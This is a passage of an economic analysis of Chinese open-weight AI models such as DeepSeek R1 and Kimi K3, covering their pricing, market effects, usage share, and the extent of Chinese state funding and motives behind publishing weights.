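R1 and K3 put very different ceilings on their rivals' prices. Developers charge by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, with one price for input (what the user sends) and another for output (what the model writes). The table gives the prices that Taboga compares, in dollars per million tokens, and, for the 2026 models, the total cost of running every test in the Intelligence Index.

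| Release | Model | Weights | Input | Output | Cost of all tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | open | $0.55 | $2.19 | – |
| Rivals at the time | OpenAI o1-preview | closed | $15.00 | $60.00 | – |
| | GPT-4o | closed | $2.50 | $10.00 | – |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | closed | $3.00 | $15.00 | – |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | open | $3.00 | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| Rivals at the time | Claude Fable 5 | closed | $10.00 | $50.00 | $5,631 |
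| | GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | $5.00 | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | $5.00 | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| | Grok 4.5 | closed | $2.00 | $6.00 | $640 |
| | GLM-5.2 | open | $1.40 | $4.40 | $712 |

R1 cost about one twenty-seventh as much as o1-preview and roughly matched the full o1 model on mathematical and scientific reasoning. Anyone could rent chips and serve it, so DeepSeek could not have raised the price much. For reasoning tasks that R1 did as well as OpenAI's model, the price ceiling fell to a few dollars per million tokens.

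Per finished task, K3 was 29% cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, 35% cheaper than Claude Opus 4.8 and 57% cheaper than Claude Fable 5. K3's output tokens cost half as much as Sol's, but the saving per task is smaller because K3 is wordy. It produced about 130 million output tokens during the tests, while the median model produced 63 million. It was also the slowest of the six models, writing at less than half the speed of Sol or Fable. Taboga concludes that K3's performance and price were both close to the frontier.

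GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore be worth buying for this set of tests if its answers were worth about $1,000 more than K3's. The cheapest model in the table, Grok 4.5, is closed and only slightly weaker than K3, and it cost about a quarter as much to run. For work that Grok could do, competition between closed models was already keeping prices below any limit K3 could set.

The open model DeepSeek V4 Pro costs about one thirty-fifth as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for output and one eleventh as much for input, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Taboga cites one developer's estimate that an hour of assisted coding costs about $10 on a leading American model and less than $0.50 on DeepSeek. Anyone who knows this and still pays $10 must believe that the closed model's advantages, including avoiding the trouble of switching, are worth at least $9.50 an hour.

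### What independent hosts charge for K3

When many companies serve identical weights, competition should push the price down towards the serving cost. This has only partly happened with K3. OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes users' requests to the companies hosting each model. In November 2026, its price list *MoonshotAI* showed 19 hosts for K3, charging between $9.50 and $22.50 per million output tokens. The most common price was Moonshot's own, $15, and more than half of the traffic went to listings at exactly that price.

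Many customers pay far less than the listed price for input, because most of what a user sends in a long session repeats earlier text, which the host has stored and bills at a lower rate. The busiest listing charged $3 per million tokens of new input, but its customers paid an average of 41 cents.

The output price has stayed high partly because companies can download K3's weights for free but may have to pay Moonshot to sell access to the model. Under the licence, quoted in Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026), a company that serves models to others must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million over 12 months. According to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, Moonshot has asked those three companies for up to 30% of what they earn from K3 and has already signed similar agreements with some smaller cloud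 companies. A 30% share of a $15 sale would leave the host $10.50.

Serving K3 probably costs less than $9.50 per million tokens of output, unless the cheapest hosts are selling at a loss. Doubleword charges $15 for immediate answers but only $7.50 if the customer can wait overnight. Demand for K3 has also exhausted Moonshot's own capacity, so hosts have had little reason to cut prices.

Moonshot raised its prices as its models improved. Its K2 model cost $0.60 for input and $2.50 for output in July 2025, according to TechTarget's *China startup Moonshot AI rivals U.S. with cheap open model*, and the output price rose sixfold in a year. Part of the rise reflects a bigger model. K2 used 32 billion of its parameters on each token, while K3.1 Pro, which is built on K3, uses 104 billion, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Computing per token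 roughly tripled, and the rest of the price increase is hard to attribute to the cost of serving. Moonshot has since reversed some of the increase, charging $2 for input and $10 for output on K3.1 Pro.

A company that publishes weights still wants to earn money from them, so it keeps the ceiling on a rival's prices higher than it has to be. A sponsor trying to hurt a joint project would do better to fund the developer directly and require a licence as permissive as R1's.

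### How investors reacted

Share prices roughly indicate which companies investors expected each release to hurt. The table shows some of the changes Taboga reports. The first period begins four days after DeepSeek published R1 because investors reacted only after people had started using and analysing the model.

| | R1, 24–27 January 2025 | K3, 15–17 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
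| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Semiconductor index (SOX) | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| OpenAI (futures) | – | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | – | −1.8% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | – | −17.1% |
| Z.ai | – | −35.1% |

The American market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies bore the worst losses. Taboga thinks R1 frightened investors mainly because of DeepSeek's cost claims. The company put the computing cost of the base model at about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research, when outside estimates for GPT-4 were around $79 million. Investors feared that if frontier models were that cheap, the world would need fewer chips. DeepSeek's figures were mostly self-reported, and later analysts doubted them. The fear also proved wrong, since Nvidia's quarterly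 revenue rose from $44 billion in the three months to April 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

K3 came with no such claim about costs. Its release hurt other Chinese developers most. Z.ai had made the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared, and MiniMax sold a similar one. Neither had much else to sell, whereas Alibaba has a cloud business and Xiaomi, whose shares rose 3.9%, sells phones. A free model takes the most business from whoever sells the closest substitute, and in July 2026 K3's closest substitutes were Chinese. A state that sponsored an open model to hurt a foreign project could hurt its own companies first.

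None of this proves that the releases caused the losses. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also marking down chipmakers generally while the war between the United States and Iran flared up again. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges, where a few buyers may set the price. Taboga did not try to separate the effect of the models from everything else, and he warns that it could have been larger than the declines, because other news may have pushed prices up. The contrast between Z.ai and Alibaba is more persuasive than any single figure, because both companies faced the same general news.

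### How much people use open models

The best public data on usage come from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, covers more than 100 trillion tokens that passed through it. Open-weight models had grown to about a third of usage by late 2025. The share of tokens from Chinese open-weight models rose from a low of 1.2% in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13% over the year. Usage jumped when developers released strong open models and stayed high afterwards, which suggests that people were using them for real work.

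Taboga adds estimates from the same marketplace. In the week of R1's release, closed models from the four leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI) handled 64% of all tokens. A year later the figure was 62%, but by the week beginning 20 July 2026 it had fallen to 23%. Most of that shift must have come before Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July.

The four developers' share fell because total usage grew faster than usage of their closed models. Those models handled 0.34 trillion tokens a week in January 2025 and 13.2 trillion in July 2026, nearly forty times as many. Over the same period, total usage grew more than a hundredfold, from 0.53 trillion to 58 trillion.

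OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch models, and it does not record what people buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Its data therefore don't support Kotasthane and colleagues' description of the 30% as a share of global usage.

Token share is also a poor measure of income. A study that Taboga cites found that between May and September 2025, closed models handled about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens at an average price of $1.86 per million, while open models cost $0.23. (Taboga calls this a sixfold difference, but by these figures it is eightfold.) Closed models therefore took about 97% of the money. At the same prices, 23% of the tokens would still bring in about 70% of it. This is a rough estimate, because prices have changed and some of the other 77% went to closed models from smaller developers.

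The same study found that the open models reached about 90% of the closed ones' performance, and that moving work to them could save customers around $25 billion a year. Most customers had not moved. Taboga's explanation is that they buy much more than the weights, including software that puts the model to work, search tools, fast servers and a contract. A hospital or a bank may also need a supplier it can hold responsible, which downloaded weights do not provide. Some governments also rule out particular suppliers, as Australia did in February 2025 when it banned DeepSeek's products from federal systems. All of this lets companies charge more for closed models than they otherwise could, however good the open weights are.

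### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's accounts so far show no sign that free models are ruining American developers. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, about 13 times its revenue in the same period of 2025, according to Financial Express. More than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 a year earlier. OpenAI has not published a comparable prospectus. Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devi halka arz öncesi güncel finansal tablolarını açıkladı* says that the company is expected to list its shares in 2027.

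Anthropic's growth slowed when K3 arrived. Its revenue rose by 144% in the second quarter, to $11.6 billion, and by 47% in the third, to $17 billion. The increase in dollars also shrank, from $6.8 billion to $5.4 billion. The company went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million, partly because it spent more on computers. But K3's weights were public for only about two months of the third quarter, and no company can more than double its sales every three months for long. Mowshowitz expects growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter.

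Anthropic does not seem to have cut the price of its best model either. Fable 5 cost $10 for input and $50 for output when K3 came out, and in October 2026 Inc. Russia reported the same prices for its successor, Fable 5.1. K3 may have had no effect, or Anthropic, like the project that raised its price to $10, may have been keeping its best model for customers with hard problems and giving up easier work.

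Free models may be limiting Anthropic's prices even though its revenue is rising. Its revenue might have grown even faster without Chinese competition, but nobody can observe that alternative. The accounts do show that a developer can earn large sums from closed models when good free ones are available. At least while demand for AI grows this quickly, a developer can lose much of its market share and still multiply its income.

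### Linux and the software industry

Sellers of software faced a similar threat in the 1990s, when open-source programs such as Linux began to offer businesses a free alternative. Many of them feared that their profits would vanish. Taboga gives four reasons why paid software survived:

- Free and paid software often suited different customers. Firms with skilled engineers wanted code they could inspect and change, while others wanted a finished product and someone to call when it broke.
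- The sellers moved into services around the software, such as security, consulting and managed databases.
- Free software lowered the cost of building new products, so demand grew for everything else they needed. Free web-server programs helped to create the commercial internet, which then needed paid databases and cloud computing.
- Some sellers adopted the free software themselves. Microsoft went from fighting Linux to offering it on its own cloud, and Oracle, which sells databases, bought the developer of the free database MySQL.

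American AI developers have started to do the same. OpenAI, Google and Nvidia have released open-weight models while continuing to sell their main products.

The comparison has limits, as Taboga acknowledges. Companies spend large sums on training open-weight models and publish them for strategic reasons, whereas volunteers wrote much of the early open-source software. Some software firms also lost heavily because free programs replaced their main product. Profits moved to other parts of the industry, and not every firm could follow.

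A joint project that sold only access to a model would be in the same position as those firms, but its members might not be. If the coalition included chipmaking countries, as Forethought proposes, it could lose money on its own model while its members' companies sold more chips and equipment to those running free models.

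## What the Chinese state does for open models

A free model can lower a rival's prices no matter who backs it, but it can be a spoiler only if a state helped create it. The Chinese government often praises open-source AI and spends heavily on AI companies, though most of that money would also go to a company that kept its weights closed.

### Official statements on open source

The government backed open-source software long before DeepSeek existed. In the early 2000s, the Chinese Academy of Sciences used public money to launch Red Flag Linux as a replacement for Microsoft Windows, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China. The national AI plan of 2017 also promoted open-source platforms.

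In 2021 the 14th Five-Year Plan made open source part of China's digital strategy. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) summarises its aims as encouraging open-source communities, governing them better and sharing more software, hardware designs, datasets and services. Five-year plans shape public investment and what local governments do, but this one came out before ChatGPT, and its drafters almost certainly weren't thinking of today's open-weight models.

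The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 emphasized open-source collaboration across borders, shared AI resources and lower barriers to developing and using AI, according to Jin and colleagues. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported that Premier Li Qiang made a similar case that month at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he also announced a Chinese-led body for international cooperation.

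A month later the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its AI+ Initiative. Its main purpose is to get AI into use, and it sets targets for science, industry, public services and government. Openness is one item among many, in a call quoted by Jin and colleagues to promote "a thriving open-source ecosystem".

The current five-year plan, the 15th, dates from March 2026. Luong says that the draft continued the emphasis on open development, but the passages she quotes are about exploring "development pathways for general artificial intelligence" and about finding valuable uses for models and improving them through practice, both of which a company could do with a closed model.

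President Xi Jinping personally endorsed open source when he opened that year's conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the *Full text* (Xi, 2026) of the speech, he mentions it only once, urging countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing". His concrete promises to developing countries don't require Chinese companies to publish anything. They were 5,000 training opportunities over five years, AI cooperation centres with six international groupings, including the African Union, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries.

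Ke Jixin, the vice-minister of industry, came closer to a promise at the same conference. He said China would provide high-performance open-source models to the world, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026). But companies train nearly all of China's leading models, so the ministry would have to rely on those companies to keep releasing them openly.

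Other parts of the government have been more cautious. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that the planning ministry has tied open-source sharing to compliance systems and that the standards body has begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models. In September 2025 the internet regulator had already published a framework for technical standards that stressed the risks of open-source models. If these rules became strict, developers might find it easier to keep their models closed.

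The American government also praises open models. Its 2025 AI Action Plan treats them as critical to American leadership in innovation, and Jin and colleagues note that both countries were advocating open-source AI before the United States tightened its controls on chip exports. Because both governments praise open models, one has to look at China's funding to find out whether it sponsors them.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

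The body that Li announced in 2025 became the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which will be based in Shanghai. Its 29 founding countries signed the agreement the day before Xi's speech, with the UN secretary-general present. Chinese state media describe it as an intergovernmental organisation that promotes global AI governance, according to NPR's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

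Homeland Security Newswire argues that the July meeting gave China's open models a political sponsor and an institution, WAICO, to spread them abroad. It adds that an institution that can spread a resource can also ration it. WAICO could not easily ration weights that people have already downloaded, but it could ration training, technical help or early access to new models.

Chinese models were spreading well before WAICO existed. Rakuten AI 3.0, Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, even though a Japanese government programme had paid for part of the work. Japan is one of the countries Forethought would want as a founder of its joint project. Singapore's national model, Sea-Lion, uses Alibaba's Qwen. Neither country needed an international organisation to get the weights. WAICO could matter more in countries that lack the engineers and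 computers to use the weights.

### Cheaper electricity

Three Chinese regions, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, have offered cloud companies discounts of up to 50% on the electricity they use to train and run AI models. The discount does not depend on whether a model is open, so giving it to Alibaba, for example, would make both its open and its closed models cheaper to serve.

The discount probably favours Chinese-made chips, if it favours anything. Luong notes that the data centres that get cheap power often use these chips, and the Financial Times report she cites describes the offer as a way to boost them.

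The saving is useful but small next to a developer's other costs. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's best AI chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* (2026). Suppose each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs 6 US cents per kilowatt-hour. Running all the chips for a year would take 1.4 billion kilowatt-hours and cost $84 million, and the full discount would save DeepSeek half of that, or $42 million. The company raised more than 300 times as much from investors in autumn 2026.

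### Vouchers and subsidised access

A computing voucher lets a company pay for time on a data centre's chips partly with public money. According to *Full Stack* (2025), a study of Chinese AI policy by the American think tank RAND, vouchers reach every part of the industry. This includes companies that make drones, robots and hospital software, most of which have no large model to publish. RAND lists the promotion of open-source models as a separate policy with a narrower reach. The total value of the vouchers is unclear.

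Vouchers can still help open models indirectly, by covering part of the cost of serving them. But the same vouchers could help a company train a closed model.

The government also subsidises the use of existing models. According to Luong, it pays part of users' costs for access through developers' own services and buys some model licences outright, because Chinese customers are reluctant to pay for software. This is an odd way to promote open weights, since people can download those for free, and paid access and licences are what closed developers sell.

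Such a subsidy could even help closed models more than open ones. In the earlier example, a task is worth $10 to a user when a closed model does it and $8 when an open one does, and serving costs $0.50. Without a subsidy, the closed model's seller could charge at most $2.50. If the government paid half the cost of using either model, the open model would cost the user $0.25, for a gain of $7.75. The closed model's seller could then charge up to $4.50, because the user would pay only $2.25 and gain the same $7.75. In the earlier notation, the price ceiling rises from s + (V − W) to s + 2(V − W). A government that wanted to favour openness would subsidise only the serving of open models, which would lower the ceiling in this example to $2.25. Luong doesn't mention such a restriction.

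These subsidies also make AI cheaper only for users in China, whereas a joint project would earn most of its money elsewhere. The project's customers can still use a published model without a Chinese voucher.

### The national AI fund

The government set up the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan (about $8.2 billion). It has separate national funds for chips and for venture capital. According to RAND's survey, the AI fund invests at every level of the industry, from chips to robots. Chipmakers have no model weights to release, so the fund cannot require every company it invests in to publish them.

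The fund buys shares rather than giving grants, so the state may make a profit if the fund pays the same price as private investors and the company does well. The investment subsidizes the company only to the extent that the fund pays more than others would, accepts worse terms or supplies money nobody else would offer.

State money overall tends to go to hardware. Fortune (2026) reports that state-backed investors anchor some of the biggest funding rounds in Chinese AI, with private investors joining them. Its example is Moore Threads, a chip designer that raised $720 million. The median funding round for a Chinese semiconductor company was about $30 million in 2026, four times the median for Chinese AI deals overall.

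### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

DeepSeek is the best test of what state investment does for an open developer, because it published R1 long before it took outside investment. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, who also runs a hedge fund, owned nearly 90% of the company until June 2026.

That month The Information reported that DeepSeek had closed its first funding round, raising more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) at a valuation of more than $50 billion. In early April, investors had been valuing it at around $10 billion, according to *美媒：DeepSeek完成首輪逾¥500億融資 特殊架構保梁文鋒控權*, a summary of The Information's reporting by the Hong Kong outlet HK01.

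Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and gave most outside investors unusually poor terms. They had to invest through a partnership he manages, got no votes in DeepSeek, and could not sell their stakes for five years. Only the national AI fund invested directly, got voting rights and was free to sell. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* gives the same terms and attributes them to Reuters, which could not verify them independently.

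The fund's stake was nevertheless tiny. It invested about 1 billion yuan ($150 million), which was 2% of the money raised and bought at most 0.3% of the company. At one point the fund had planned to lead the round, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint.

The second round, in autumn 2026, was twice the size of the first. DeepSeek first sought 50 billion yuan, then raised its target to 80 billion and finally to about 100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. Reuters' *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026) also gives about 100 billion, citing two people with knowledge of the matter.

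Company records that became public in November confirm part of this. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that the investors hold 17.3% of DeepSeek through a partnership and that the company was valued at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion) after the round. The records do not include the amount raised, but 17.3% of 615.5 billion yuan is about 106 billion, close to the 105.5 billion in press reports.

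The table shows the main investors. Each second-round amount is the investor's share of the partnership multiplied by a total of 105.5 billion yuan.

| | June 2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total raised | over 50 billion yuan | about 105.5 billion yuan |
| Valuation | over $50 billion | $91.7 billion |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 billion | – |
| Tencent (internet company) | 10 billion | 10.1 billion |
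| CATL (battery maker) | 5 billion | 10.1 billion |
| China Mobile (state-owned) | – | 8.1 billion |
| CITIC Securities (state-controlled) | – | 8.1 billion |
| National AI fund | 1 billion | – |

State-owned investors were much more prominent the second time. China Mobile and CITIC Securities together supplied 15% of the money, and China Telecom, another state-owned company, also took part. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* describes some investors as among the country's most powerful state-backed institutions.

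Estimates of the state's total share vary. World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*, drawing on the Chinese news site Guancha, says that state capital provided more than a fifth. A reported figure of 27% would be up from 2% in June, but the company records reported so far do not confirm it. The total depends partly on how one classifies funds that mix public and private money.

Both percentages are shares of the money raised in a round, and the state's stake in DeepSeek is much smaller. If state-owned investors supplied 20% to 27% of the second round, that round gave them roughly 3.5% to 4.7% of the company. ITHome's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) calculates that Liang still holds about 67%, directly and indirectly.

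The new funding also gave investors little influence over what DeepSeek publishes. World Journal reports that the national fund got votes but most other outside investors again did not, and that some state-owned investors stayed out because they would not accept those terms. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will keep developing open models. The Wall Street Journal reports that some investors are pushing the other way, urging the company to find more ways to charge its users.

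The state's money was probably not essential either. Without it, the second round would still have raised 77 to 84 billion yuan, well above DeepSeek's original target, and other investors might have taken up the rest. The national fund's stake is also hard to describe as a subsidy, because it seems to have been a good investment. If the fund has kept its shares, they have risen in value by up to half since June.

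State backing may still have helped DeepSeek in ways the accounts do not show. A state-owned shareholder can reassure customers and officials, and DeepSeek needs Huawei chips, electricity and permission to list its shares in China. Beijing can also influence a Chinese company without owning any of it. If officials privately asked Liang to keep publishing, the ownership records would not show it.

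### Waste and private money

RAND concluded in June 2025 that most of the growth in Chinese AI comes from innovation at private companies. It expects state support to help these companies compete by adding talent and capital to an already strong sector. It also considers some of the spending wasteful, particularly the inefficient distribution of AI chips to companies.

Data centres in the cheap-power regions are an example of such waste. Luong notes that they were using only 20–30% of their capacity, despite the government's support, while Chinese developers were complaining that they lacked computing power. Many of these developers want advanced American chips, and data centres with older hardware, far from their customers, are a poor substitute.

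RAND published its study before the AI+ Initiative and before DeepSeek took outside money, so the state's share of funding may have grown since, but it still looks like a minority. State-owned investors supplied perhaps 14–19% of the about 156 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its two rounds. The national AI fund is not the state's only fund, but its entire $8.2 billion is small compared with the tens of billions of dollars that RAND says Chinese technology companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance are investing in AI.

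### How much goes to openness itself

Some public money goes specifically to open AI. Luong says governments in Beijing, Guangdong and Hangzhou have each invested millions in developing it. The national government funds large open datasets, including one from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a public laboratory. State-affiliated bodies also helped found the OpenAtom Foundation, which has promoted open-source technology since 2020.

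The known amounts are modest. If the local programmes came to $100 million, they would be about 1% the size of the national AI fund. Companies, not public laboratories, developed all 13 of the leading open models listed earlier, although Z.ai has made some of its GLM models with Tsinghua, a public university.

Luong sees a larger role for the state. She points out that the number of Chinese open models rose from 32 in 2022 to 337 in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, while the state provided funding and policy support. But the number of American open models rose by more over the same period, from 213 to 622, though from a higher base. Chinese open models outnumbered Chinese closed ones by 2023, two years before the AI+ Initiative. Earlier policies could have contributed, but the measures of 2025 and 2026 cannot have started the trend.

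American policy may also have contributed. Jin and colleagues counted how often developers on GitHub copied open-source projects related to language models to work on them. Around major American policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for Chinese projects and by 0.012 for American ones. The difference was largest for announcements that restricted exports of advanced chips. The result fits the idea that Chinese developers turn to open models when they are less sure of getting foreign technology, which would happen without any payment from Beijing. However, copying code is not the same as publishing a model, and other events may have coincided with the announcements.

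General state support can help open models even if it isn't intended to. When cheap electricity or state investment goes to a company that publishes its models anyway, the next free model may be stronger or arrive sooner. That can be enough to meet the second condition for a spoiler, and the state pays nothing extra to have the weights published. The effect depends on how much the support adds to what the company could raise elsewhere. It probably added little for DeepSeek in 2026, but it might add more for a smaller developer with fewer willing investors.

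Very little of China's known spending therefore goes specifically toward making models open. The government encourages companies to publish their models, but neither Luong nor Jin and colleagues describe an order to do so. Under the terms reported so far, a Chinese developer could keep its cheap electricity, vouchers and state-owned shareholders even if it closed its next model.

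## Whether harming rivals is the purpose

Chinese developers keep publishing their models even though almost none of their state support depends on it, so they must have other reasons for doing so. If Beijing encourages the releases partly to hurt American companies, they come closer to being spoilers.

Kotasthane and colleagues offer five explanations: training is cheap, publishing brings prestige, it damages American companies' revenue, the state can absorb the cost, and free models help sell Chinese cloud services and hardware. They reject a sixth, that Chinese companies have too few chips to serve their own users. Some of their evidence supports a seventh, that a lagging company can gain users and trust by being open, whether or not anyone else loses money. They treat this as part of the attack on American revenue.

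All seven could be partly true, but they predict different behaviour.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Training is cheap | Companies publish cheap models and keep expensive ones closed |
| A company that is behind gains users and trust | Laggards publish, and a company that takes the lead stops |
| Prestige | Companies publish their best models, and officials celebrate |
| Damage to American revenue | Licences let anyone resell the model, and Beijing objects when a company keeps one closed |
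| Cheap capital from the state | The companies that publish live on state money |
| Sales of cloud services and hardware | Companies that own clouds publish, and the others stay closed |
| Too few chips | Companies short of chips publish, and well-equipped ones stay closed |

### Cheap training and cheap capital

Chinese companies spend less on training than the top American companies. Kai-Fu Lee, who founded the Chinese developer 01.AI, puts their training budgets at under a tenth of the Americans'. DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that training R1 cost $294,000, on top of the $5.6 million it had already spent on the base model. Distillation may account for some of the saving. Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. Kyle Chan (2026), in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, doubts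 that distillation alone could have brought K3 so close to the leading American models.

A low cost makes it easier to give a model away, but it isn't a reason to give it away. DeepSeek could have sold access to R1 and kept the weights. Companies also don't always keep their expensive models closed. Alibaba did with its bigger Qwen3-Max, but Moonshot published K3, a far larger model than any it had released before. Kotasthane and colleagues cite an estimate of about $200 million for training a frontier open-weight model in 2026, more than thirty times what DeepSeek reported for R1 and its base model together.

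The same paper traces the state's spending power to household savings. Capital controls make it hard for Chinese families to invest abroad, so their money stays in state-owned banks and gives the government cheap funds for the industries it favours. Provincial governments also offer vouchers covering 20–50% of the cost of training a model on rented computers. By early 2026 Chinese companies had registered 820 language models with the internet regulator. Kotasthane and his co-authors argue that so many well-funded competitors drive prices to zero, until publishing the weights becomes the normal way to survive.

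That explains why China has so many developers better than it explains why they publish their weights. A company in a price war can sell access below cost and still keep its weights private. DeepSeek published R1 before it had any outside investors. Moonshot raised its output price sixfold between K2 and K3, which would have been hard if prices were falling to zero.

### Prestige

Openness lets China claim a title it could not otherwise win. K3 ranked third among all models, but the city government could announce it as the world's largest open model in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026).

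Kotasthane and colleagues say there is no evidence that the party or the state was involved in DeepSeek's breakthrough. They think R1's warm reception abroad persuaded the government to put off restricting such models and promote them instead. On that account, national prestige explains why Beijing welcomed R1 after its release, but not DeepSeek's decision to publish it.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, wanted recognition for his company. In a 2024 interview that Kotasthane and his co-authors quote, he called open source "more of a cultural behavior than a commercial one" and said that contributing to it earned DeepSeek respect. He complained that Chinese companies had long left innovation to others and concentrated on making money from applications. He said DeepSeek aimed to "reach the technical frontier and drive the development of the entire ecosystem".

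Liang mentioned OpenAI only to say that keeping its models closed could not stop others from catching up. He called the advantages of closed models "temporary". Someone who believes that has little reason to guard his own weights, even if he wishes OpenAI no harm.

### Yang Zhilin changes his mind

Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, was at first sceptical of open models. In March 2024, when the Kimi models were still closed, he said that closed models would "definitely be better" in the end because they attract more talent and money. He thought it would very likely be irrational for a company with a leading model to publish it. "It's the laggards who might do that instead," he said, or they might publish a small model "to stir things up". He added that a laggard would lose nothing because its model had no value unless it was open.

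Ten months later DeepSeek released R1. The Wire China's *Who Is Moonshot AI?* (2025) describes how Moonshot lost momentum, began publishing its own models and recovered with K2. By Yang's reasoning in 2024, Moonshot was publishing its models because it had fallen behind. When an interviewer asked him in August 2025 whether openness was a belief or a market manoeuvre, he acknowledged that it was a mix of both.

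Publishing Kimi's weights also meant that when another company hosts the model, that company gets the users' data. In *Interviews with Moonshot AI's CEO, Yang Zhilin*, a translation of conversations from early 2024, Yang predicted that user data would eventually improve AI more than bigger base models would. In return for giving up this data, Moonshot gets free engineering help. GMT8 Press' *Kimi Yang Zhilin* (2026) reports his claim that open models such as Kimi K2.5 are becoming a standard that hardware makers use to demonstrate how fast their products are.

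Yang comes closest to describing harm as a purpose with the phrase "to stir things up", but he was talking about what other companies might do. In the early interviews, he says that Moonshot is "not a company built for the sake of competing" and that it doesn't want to be the Chinese version of anything. He sounds more patriotic in an article for People's Daily, where he writes about offering accessible AI to the world and contributing "Chinese insights and strength".

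The 2024 interview is good evidence because Yang was explaining a strategy he had not adopted and had no need to defend. Still, founders choose their words for their audience, and few would admit to wanting to ruin a competitor. Yang's motives matter more than most chief executives' because he owns about 51.8% of Moonshot's Chinese entity, according to Caixin Global's *In Profile* (2026). Liang holds an even larger share of DeepSeek.

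Kotasthane and colleagues quote Yang to support the idea that open models are meant to undermine American business. They also quote Lee, who says that Chinese companies "cannot win on a closed-source basis, so they share", and compares the result to a study group. Both men describe how a weaker company keeps up. American companies may lose revenue, but the strategy would be worth following even if they lost none.

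### Alibaba's cloud

Alibaba has the clearest commercial motive. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, said in 2025 that the company benefits from open source because "it will drive demand for AI", including a lot of demand for running models. Alibaba rents out the computers that run them. Its cloud revenue grew by 34% in the third quarter of 2025, and the AI-related part more than doubled.

In early 2026 Tsai distinguished companies like Alibaba from "pure-play model developers", which struggle to earn anything from open models. Moonshot and DeepSeek are much closer to that description, yet they also release open models. Alibaba itself earns nothing directly when someone abroad runs a Qwen model on an American cloud. Cloud sales can therefore explain Alibaba's releases, particularly those that win customers in China and the rest of Asia, but they don't fully explain why Chinese companies release open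 models.

Kotasthane and his co-authors extend the argument to hardware, because AI needs electricity and China makes over 80% of the world's solar panels. The link to open weights is weak, since a data centre needs power and can buy Chinese panels whether its models are open or closed.

Tsai has also said that after another Chinese company released R1, Alibaba's AI team cancelled their holiday travel and slept on the office floor until they had a competitive model to release. Lohn (2026) told the US-China Commission, which advises Congress, that American developers hardly compete inside China because they block Chinese users and China's internet filters block them. Chinese developers are therefore mostly trying to beat one another in their home market.

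### Is China short of chips?

Kotasthane and colleagues call the shortage of chips for serving users a "myth". They accept that export controls make it hard for Chinese companies to build serving fleets as large as American ones, but they report that Chinese cloud providers have spare capacity and that older chips handle ordinary requests well enough. They argue that DeepSeek stopped accepting new users in January 2025 simply because it had failed to plan for a sudden rush.

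Alibaba has more computing power than any other developer in China, yet it publishes the most models. Startups with few chips have often tried to sell access first and published their models only later, as Moonshot did. Meta published Llama although it owned huge numbers of chips and faced no export controls.

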